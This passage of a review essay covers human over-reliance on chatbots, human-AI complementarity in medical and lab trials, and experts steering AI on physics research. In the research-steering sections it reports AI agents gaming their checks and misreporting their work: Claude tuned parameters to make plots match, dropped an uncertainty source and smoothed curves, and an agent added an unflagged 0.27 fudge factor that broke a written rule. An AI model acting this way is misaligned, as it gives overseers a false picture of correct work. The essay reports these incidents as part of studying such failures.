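Right answers helped more than wrong ones hurt, raising accuracy by about 25 points. Averaging the two conditions gives about 51%, so people whose chatbot was wrong half the time still did slightly better than people with no chatbot. If they behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would do net harm only if it was wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. (Whether they would do better than the chatbot alone is a separate question.)

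In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, this time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. With the limit, people who opened the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and they learned right after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

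However, payment and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles without the chatbot.

| Condition | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot (one puzzle each) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot gives the wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

A wrong answer from the chatbot seems to have reduced the paid group's accuracy at least as much as the unpaid group's. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Outside a laboratory, users rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right.

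### Is it surrender?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but still judge the result. Although the term describes how a person thinks, the experiments measured only the outcome, and Shaw and Nave counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender. That would include an answer from a participant who read the chatbot's explanation, thought it over and found it convincing.

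It can also be sensible to accept an answer from a source that is usually right. The researchers made the chatbot fail on half of the puzzles, and the participants had no reason to expect so many errors. Some of the extra rejections in the third experiment may have happened because people learned that this particular chatbot made mistakes. Shaw and Nave accept much of this objection and write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw describes the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use.

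But the objection doesn't explain everything. The puzzles are short enough for people to check the answers themselves, and the paid group rejected twice as many wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Many people can evidently tell right answers from wrong ones but don't always make the effort. "Unchecked acceptance" would describe this as well as "surrender" does, without implying that the person has stopped thinking.

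### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline any of them. Online texts seldom mention such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered incorrectly.

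In the first experiment, participants could ask the model each question. The later experiments used wrong answers the model had given earlier. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI answers | No | 36% | 6% |
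| Saved AI answers | No | 44% | 3% |
| Confidence ratings added | No | 17% | 1% |
| Confidence ratings added | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Reminder of the stakes with each question | No | 32% | 2% |
| Reminder of the stakes with each question | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people with the AI answered about 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

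Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, which is that participants with the AI were too sure of their answers and their threshold may not have changed. In the condition where a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, it made sense for anyone more than 50% sure to answer, and participants with the AI were about 74% sure on average.

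The researchers also argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what people know at the time, and the participants didn't know the AI was wrong. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so it was reasonable to expect a chatbot to know the answers.

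The drop in correct answers is more worrying than the drop in "I don't know". Since people with the AI got fewer questions right, some must have missed questions they would have got right alone. But all five experiments used the same six questions, and the stakes were small. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. In that case, the change would mostly be an improvement.

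### Signs in interaction logs

The researchers in these experiments knew which answers were wrong, but a company that runs a chatbot usually doesn't, so it would help to recognize over-reliance from the way people work. Liu and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot for three tasks: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarizing a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They planted errors in the chatbot's replies and had it defend those errors if anyone objected.

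Software then cut the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. The researchers looked for groups in which people over-relied unusually often or rarely, and found five patterns.

| Behaviour | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pasted long passages five or six times a minute | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
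| Starting the task | No clear pattern | Read the task carefully first |
| Consulting the reply | Went back to it for each item in the ranking | Read it, then ranked the items independently |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small changes in specific places |
| Hesitating | Paused, asked the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No clear pattern |

The link between copying and over-reliance comes partly from how over-reliance was measured. In the summary and trip tasks, the score counted the planted errors that remained in the final text, and anyone who pastes whole passages also pastes the errors in them. Careful reading at the start is more informative because it doesn't affect the score directly.

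The hesitant users paused before going on, which gave them a chance to avoid the error, but they took their question to the same chatbot that had made it. This pattern came from only nine people or log segments in one task, and most of the other patterns also appeared in a single task. A company could use the patterns to decide when to suggest a check, but it couldn't use them to tell whether a particular user has accepted an error.

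### Finding errors or doubting everything

When a remedy leads users to reject more wrong answers, they may have become better at finding errors or just more suspicious. Better error detection raises *d*, the share of wrong answers they reject, without raising *f*, the share of right answers they reject, while general suspicion raises both. If a model gives 200 answers and 190 are right, raising both rates by 10 percentage points would catch one more wrong answer but lead the user to reject 19 more right ones. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payment with feedback raised *d* without raising *f*. Other remedies have been tested less completely.

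One idea is to make the model's reasoning easier to follow. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed each of 125 students ten worked solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Three of the formats were interactive. They let students move through the steps with buttons, gave each quantity its own colour and kept a summary of the problem on screen.

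| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures, but they did not differ significantly from one another on the verdicts. Students also worked slightly faster with the interactive formats, taking about 58 to 60 seconds per solution instead of 65, although this difference could be chance.

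Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. High scores in the first column could therefore come from suspicion rather than from detecting errors. The second column separates the two, because a suspicious student still has to find the step with the error. The displays seem to help people find errors, but with only one correct solution per student, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. The students also knew they were looking for mistakes, while people reading an ordinary chat often aren't looking for any.

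Users tend to check polished documents less, so a long draft may need a different remedy. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that make people stop and think before they accept one. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Participants gave a first impression and then did one of the following before their final verdict:

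- identified an assumption behind a step in the plan
- considered what would happen if the most important step failed or changed
- did both
- simply clicked "Proceed"

The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and rejected the fewest sound drafts, which is consistent with better error detection. It missed significantly fewer errors than the what-if group, which missed the most, but not significantly fewer than the group with no prompt. So the experiment doesn't establish that the assumptions prompt is better than no prompt. Participants still rated the what-if prompt as more helpful, which suggests that users' opinions are a poor guide to which prompts work.

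After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the group with no prompt. But the adjusted analysis also reverses another of their results, that people gave less accurate feedback on tasks with planted errors. They may have coded accurate and inaccurate feedback the wrong way round in this analysis, which would explain the reversal and mean that the adjusted and unadjusted analyses agree. Otherwise, the prompt may have made people's feedback less accurate.

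Changing the chatbot's tone is simpler than adding a prompt. Yazan and colleagues gave people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. The chatbot was neutral with some participants, while with others it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

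The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. It had no clear effect on whether people checked the answer. It also did not significantly change their accuracy, perhaps because some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong option.

Yazan and colleagues emphasize the effect of warmth on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. If so, a cooler tone would lower trust in both, reducing over-reliance but increasing under-reliance.

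Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, with no clear overall effect. Those who judged a question too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly less accurate when it was right. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people about chatbots would have the same benefit.

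Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Eighty-two people used ordinary websites to check all six questions, and 63 used them for none. Visiting more of these sites did not predict higher accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on questions where they consulted more tools than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore come from other traits they share rather than from the extra checking.

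Shaw advises people who want to protect their own thinking to work out an answer first and then use the AI to challenge or refine it. None of these experiments tested that advice, but it fits what some participants with low over-reliance told Liu and colleagues. They said they had started with an outline or idea of their own.

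## Whether a person and a model together do better than the model alone

A person can do better with a model than without it and still do worse than the model would have done alone. Suppose a shopper solves 50% of a set of price problems unaided, the model alone solves 95%, and the two together solve 80%. The shopper has gained 30 percentage points but would have gained 45 by copying the model's answers.

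The pair in this example meets the lower of two standards, which is to do better than the person alone. The higher standard, complementarity, is to do better than either partner alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing errors:

error of the pair < the smaller of the person's error and the model's error

A patient deciding whether to consult a chatbot only needs to know whether they would do better with it than without it. But when a hospital decides whether doctors should revise a model's diagnoses, it needs to know whether the revised diagnoses are more accurate than the model's own, at least if accuracy is the only concern.

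### When challenges raise accuracy

Researchers usually measure the uptake rate *u* and the capitulation rate *c* with scripted challenges, but a real user chooses what to challenge: a share *d* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones. If the model's first answers have accuracy *p*, the user's challenges repair a share (1 − *p*)*du* of all answers and spoil a share *pfc*. Accuracy after steering is therefore

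*p*(1 − *fc*) + (1 − *p*)*du*

Steering helps only if (1 − *p*)*du* is greater than *pfc*, which means that *p* must be below *du* / (*du* + *fc*).

A user might challenge half of a model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones (*d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1), and the model might fix 60% of the challenged errors and give up 40% of the challenged right answers (*u* = 0.6, *c* = 0.4). At these rates, the break-even point is a model that is right about 88% of the time on its own (0.30 / 0.34).

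| First answers right (of 100) | Errors fixed | Right answers lost | Right after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 76.2 |
| 88 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 88.1 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 92.7 |

The same user helps the weakest of these models but harms the strongest. The user would help the strongest model only if they challenged fewer than 4% of its correct answers, or if the model gave up fewer than 16% of the correct answers they challenged.

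The formula assumes a single round of challenges and rates that don't change as models improve. A strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to notice and fix, which would lower *d* and *u*. But such a model may also keep its right answers more often when challenged, which would lower *c*. The rates in the example are illustrative, and real users may get different results than a script would.

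The formula also assumes that users only challenge answers. Users also add facts, which may help even a very accurate model, and leave out facts, which can make the model's first answers less accurate than its answers on tests.

### The record before chatbots

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pairs did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the person or the AI did best alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the main results as Hedges' *g*, a difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of scores.

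| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better partner, all experiments | −0.23 |
| Pair against the better partner, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better partner, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Working in pairs tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on content creation. According to The Living Library, the search covered studies from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of them predate the widespread use of chatbots. But the last two rows fit the formula, in which a person has less to add as the model gets better.

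### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both standards with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

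Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, which works out to a rate of a little under half for the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing where to seek care. Overall, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

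The transcripts show that the models' knowledge was lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. Their users then named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. So about 26 percentage points were lost by the time the models replied, and at least 34 more between the replies and the users' final answers.

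To understand the first loss, the researchers read 30 transcripts. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of these users supplied more later. Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards one explanation.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

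The second loss suggests that users had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Users named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's list at random. Some of this loss may come from the scoring, which favoured longer lists because it counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant.

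### Why simulated users did too well

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. Their choices varied far too little between runs. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right course of action or none did. Their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to how difficult real people found it.

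A simulated patient is probably better than a real one at passing on a written case and recognizing a good suggestion. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar problem with exam questions. GPT-4o, playing the user, failed to reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training it on real conversations raised the correlation between its results and real users' results from about 0.4 to about 0.64.

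### Letting the model ask the questions

If users don't know which symptoms matter, the model could ask about them, as a doctor would. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this through the Fitbit app with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a Gemini chatbot. One let the user guide the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

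The four versions that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-guided one. An answer counted as accurate if one of the chatbot's top five diagnoses matched the one a participant later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that asked standard medical questions (77.5%) and versions that chose their own (72.1%). Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot, but they could not ask questions themselves.

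People may also like being asked for context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a health chatbot that asked for context before answering over the model it was based on, and found it more helpful.

These results suggest a remedy for the first loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment. The second loss could remain, because Breda and colleagues scored only the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users concluded or did. A person could answer every question well, receive the right diagnosis and still decide to stay at home.

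### Doctors, students and novices

Doctors working with a model can do worse than the model alone, despite their expertise. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (2025) examined chat logs from two trials and found no link between how physicians gave GPT-4 a case and how well they scored. Some pasted in the whole case, while others pasted parts of it, summarized it or typed short queries as if into a search engine. The difficulty may therefore lie less in how much of the case physicians gave GPT-4 than in how they used its replies.

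The result also depends on the task. In another trial, which used cases about managing a patient's care, GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the collaboration between clinicians and AI by structuring it. They set up a version of GPT-4 to assess each case itself, compare its assessment with the clinician's and comment on where the two disagreed. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

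| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's view | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's view first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Both arrangements clearly met the lower standard. Neither beat the AI alone, although the AI's score comes from only 30 responses and did not differ significantly from either group's. Working out an answer before consulting the AI, as Shaw advises, brought no advantage here. Clinicians who saw the AI's view first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When clinicians answered first, their answers also seemed to influence the AI's analysis, despite instructions to analyse the case independently, which would make its second opinion less useful.

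In a newer trial, physicians became more accurate with a model's help but missed some of the possible gain. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, a system built on Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts in the paper.

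| Whose answer | Right (of 736) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| The right one whenever either had it | 692 | 94.0% |

The physicians gained almost 12 points but would have gained nearly 17 by always accepting CORA's answer. If they had always known whether to trust their own answer or CORA's, they would have beaten CORA by more than 6 points. Their knowledge and CORA's therefore differed enough for the two to do better together than either would alone, but the physicians could not reliably tell whose answer was right.

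Citations were an imperfect guide to whether CORA was right. Physicians adopted 77% of its corrections when they judged that at least one source supported its answer, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they kept only 8 of 23 right answers of their own when a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, compared with 23 of 25 when no source did. Giving weight to the sources was reasonable, since CORA was right more often when physicians found them supportive. However, the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer.

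People with less training often gain more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several 2025 models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of four tests. Even with plenty of time, though, they often did worse than the models alone.

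Physical work is different because a chatbot can't do it alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices carried out laboratory tasks over several sessions, some with access to models and some without. Access helped with one task, cell culture, but did not help more of them complete the main sequence of tasks. Few people in either group finished that sequence, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

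### Pairs that beat both partners

Some pairs do better than either partner alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested decisions about how much stock to order. A conventional optimization method suggested an order, and then a person, a model or both in turn could revise it. When the model revised the order and a person made the final decision, the average score was 0.534, about 10% above the 0.484 of the better partner alone.

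The result was highly significant across participants, but it comes from only three sequences of demand. The model or the person might do better on three different sequences, and the significance test did not account for this.

People and models can also complement each other without conversing. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and AI systems. Pooling diagnoses from both groups gave better results than using either group alone, because people and models made different errors that partly cancelled out. Pooling keeps the judgements independent, whereas in a conversation the person and the model can influence each other.

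The evidence from ordinary chats is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues had people answer 396 questions on maths, physics and morality, with and without GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When people answered a question alone before using a model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers with its help, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. Part of GPT-4o's imbalance is unavoidable, since nobody can improve on a model that always answers a question correctly by itself. But when people using GPT-4o got these questions wrong, it had given them the right answer in only 36% of cases. Many of these people had asked a related but ambiguous question, often with important details missing.

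*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people in the same study and concluded that people with GPT-4o did outperform GPT-4o alone. The two papers probably differ because they scored the models alone differently. Chang and colleagues let the models write freely and found a 25-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama. Riedl and Weidmann report 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, a 32-point gap, so their scores may include tests in which the models could answer only with a letter. Free writing is the fairer comparison because it is closer to what users get in a chat.

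Riedl and Weidmann also use "synergy" for gains over the person alone, which is a lower standard than beating the better partner. Their headline gains of 16 points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o are gains over the person alone. Their best evidence that pairs beat the better partner comes from questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone. On those questions, pairs were 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the better partner (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1), though this estimate also depends on how the researchers scored the models.

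Conversation may help because it can change the model's answer. When Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment with fixed advice, people who received the advice did worse than people who didn't on every question where the AI was wrong. In Chang and colleagues' conversations, when users correctly answered a question the model almost always failed alone, the model had given them the right answer in nearly half of the cases.

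### What makes someone a better partner

Some people get more out of a model than others, and not simply because they know more. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with a model, adjusting for question difficulty. Using two abilities predicted people's answers better than using one. The correlation between the two was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. The second figure is probably more reliable, and it means that people who do well alone also tend to do well with a model, but with many exceptions.

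People who performed poorly on their own gained the most, and differences in ability were 59% smaller with a model than without one. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the best performers had less room to improve.

The researchers then looked for signs that users considered what the model knew and could do, a skill they relate to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and intend. In the price example, a shopper might write, "You can't know this, but the shop works out the rise from the original price." Language models rated each user's messages for these signs. Users with higher ratings received better replies and did better with a model, but they did not do clearly better alone. How well users did alone did not predict the quality of the replies they received.

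Perspective-taking correlated modestly (0.22) with the part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability. The ratings are imprecise, since individual human raters agreed poorly with one another and the models' ratings matched the human ones only moderately.

The same person tended to get better replies on questions where they showed more perspective-taking than usual, which a fixed trait, such as general experience with chatbots, can't explain. But the perspective-taking ratings came from the users' own messages, and a clear, complete message might get both a high rating and a good reply even if the user hadn't thought about the model. The researchers did not train anyone in perspective-taking, so it is unknown whether training would help people work better with a model.

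## How experts steer long research projects

In most experiments on steering, the researchers already know the right answer. A research project has no answer key, and an expert may steer the model for days or weeks before anyone can tell whether the result is right. In that time, the expert can choose a direction, supply a missing idea, demand a check and judge the result. Suppose the price example were a research problem, and the goal were a formula for a cut and a rise by any fraction *r*:

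| What the expert does | In the price example |
|---|---|
| Chooses a direction | "Find a formula for any percentage, not just 20." |
| Supplies a missing idea | "The rise applies to the reduced price." |
| Demands a check | "What does your formula give for a cut and a rise of 100%?" |
| Judges the result | Decides whether the formula is right and worth having |

The check works because the expert can predict its outcome without knowing the formula. A price that falls by 100% drops to zero, and a rise of 100% leaves it at zero. The correct formula, 100 × (1 − *r*²), also gives zero when *r* is 1, but a model that calculated the rise from the original price would get 100.

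### A physics paper written through prompts

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a calculation in particle physics and write a paper about it. His account appeared on Anthropic's website in March 2026. He allowed himself only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by GPT or Gemini if he had also obtained it through text prompts.

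Schwartz chose the problem himself, picking one he was confident he could solve without help so that he could check every step. It concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was to correct the prediction there. The leading models all failed when he asked them for the whole paper in a single prompt.

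He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each propose a plan and combine the best ideas. The final plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved the result of each task in its own file, so it could look up earlier work instead of keeping the whole project in its context. Claude still needed supervision. After finishing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, it said it was ready for the second stage.

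By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. Claude fixed most of these problems once he pointed them out. After a couple more days, he asked it to check again, and it found nothing wrong.

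But the next plot was wrong too. Schwartz had asked for a band showing the uncertainty from three sources. Claude left out one source because its effect seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. Schwartz recommends asking for checks until the model finds nothing new, but this plot shows that a final check that finds no new errors is weak evidence that the work is correct.

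The most serious error was in the paper's central formula, which splits the calculation into simpler parts. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later results depended on it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first, then needed hours to confirm where it was. He then sent one short prompt telling Claude that its "collinear sector" (the part for particles that travel close together) was wrong and that it should derive a new version from first principles. Claude fixed the formula and redid the calculations that depended on it.

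In this case, detecting the error was harder than getting the model to fix it, although the experiments on uptake showed that models often fail to act on corrections. Detecting it also took an expert, since a user without this training could hardly have known that the formula belonged to another system.

Schwartz also had to tell Claude which checks to do, even though they were standard in the field. One was to see whether the new result agreed with simpler calculations where both apply. Each check revealed mistakes in the equations or the code. He estimates that a student who didn't know how to do the checks might need two weeks for each, while Claude took about five minutes.

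He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. GPT solved the hardest integral. The models caught some of each other's errors, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms. Their agreement was useful evidence, but he still had to go through the work himself.

Pressing Claude harder on a difficult point carried a different risk, because it would eventually give Schwartz "the answer I seemed to want", whether or not it had a justification. This resembles capitulation in the pushback experiments, but it is harder to spot in research because there is no answer key. Claude could confirm an expert's wrong suspicion. Schwartz's prompt about the central formula was safer in this respect, because he asked for a new derivation, which he could inspect, instead of a verdict. He also gave Claude standing instructions to show each calculation or say "I don't know", but he found that such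 instructions helped only a little.

The paper took two weeks and went through more than 110 drafts. It contains a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months without AI, and he puts the speed-up at a factor of ten. His time estimates imply a factor of about 6 to 11, so ten is near the top of the range.

Users may need to steer this heavily only in the first project of its kind. *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) describes calculations in the same theory of the strong nuclear force. These calculations break down into steps that can each be checked. Once an agent had successfully completed one calculation, the same instructions worked well for similar ones. The agent could then finish and verify these within hours, with little effort from the user.

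### Thirty-three sessions on the wrong design

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) records an expert's interventions more systematically. The expert, a physicist, supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions as it built CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent could test its code against the output of CLASS-PT, an established program that makes the same predictions.

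Nguyen recorded 15 events in which something needed fixing or supervision. According to the paper, the agent resolved ten of them using the tests. In two more, the physicist sped up the fix by noticing that numbers were the wrong size. The tests had missed this because they compared only the shapes of curves. The other three needed the physicist's judgement and took up most of the project.

After 24 sessions, the simplest predictions agreed with CLASS-PT to within 1%. Six others, which account for how galaxies' own motions distort their apparent positions, were off by 8% to 86%. The agent spent the next 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, but each change improved one prediction and made another worse.

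The cause was in the design. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the distribution of galaxies, and large-scale flows of matter blur it. The program describes the blurring with the factor

e^(−Σ²*k*²)

where *k* represents the scale and Σ² the strength of the blurring. The agent had assumed that Σ² was the same in every direction. This let it work out the effects of direction in advance and store them as fixed tables of coefficients. But the motions of galaxies make the blurring stronger along the observer's line of sight, so Σ² depends on the angle. No fixed set of coefficients can reproduce this exactly, however carefully the agent tunes them.

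Nguyen first asked the agent, without mentioning any physics, to consider whether its design could represent the problem at all. The agent reaffirmed the design and went back to adjusting coefficients. It changed the design only when the physicist supplied the missing idea, that the blurring depends on direction. The agent then rebuilt this part of the program in a single session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

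In its first sessions, the agent had already found two branches in the CLASS-PT code. One handled direction correctly, but the agent had reasonably picked the other, simpler one. The physicist's hint gave it a reason to go back to the correct branch. Nguyen acknowledges that pointing the agent to that branch without explaining the physics might have worked as well, but did not test this.

A shared log of earlier attempts did not help either. It kept the agent from repeating a failed fix, but the agent kept trying variations on it. Nguyen now recommends that a person review the work after about 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement. That rule would have brought the physicist in around session 30 instead of session 56.

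The redesign left two of the nine predictions slightly outside the target. The agent multiplied one term by a number between 0 and 1, searched for the best value and found that 0.27 brought all nine within 1%. The code passed every test, and the agent saved the change. The project had a written rule against fudge factors, but the agent treated the number as a free parameter in an existing formula and did not flag it.

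Nguyen asked what 0.27 corresponded to in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it was nothing. Setting the number to zero pushed some of the other errors above 1%, a sign that the number was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Like the 100% price cut, this check tests an extreme case where the expert knows roughly what should happen. The correct fix was three lines of code with no tuned numbers.

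The paper's appendix lists the introduction of the 0.27 patch as one of the ten events in the agent's favour, so the agent resolved at most nine real problems without help.

Nguyen concludes that whether the code could be trusted depended more on the supervision than on the model's capability. The project varied neither supervision nor capability, so it can't establish this. The physicist also stepped in mainly when the agent was stuck, and observed no cases of misleading advice. Such a record would probably miss cases where the agent would have done better without the physicist.

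### Dividing a proof between people and a model

The 2025 homogenization proof is an earlier example of a division of labour. Homogenization theory describes how a material with a fine repeating structure behaves at large scales. Liu and colleagues first ran AIM, a system of several cooperating agents, on the whole problem, but it left a substantial gap. They then split the problem into six parts.

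| Part of the proof | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Expanding the equations at two scales | People, because AIM made errors in the algebra |
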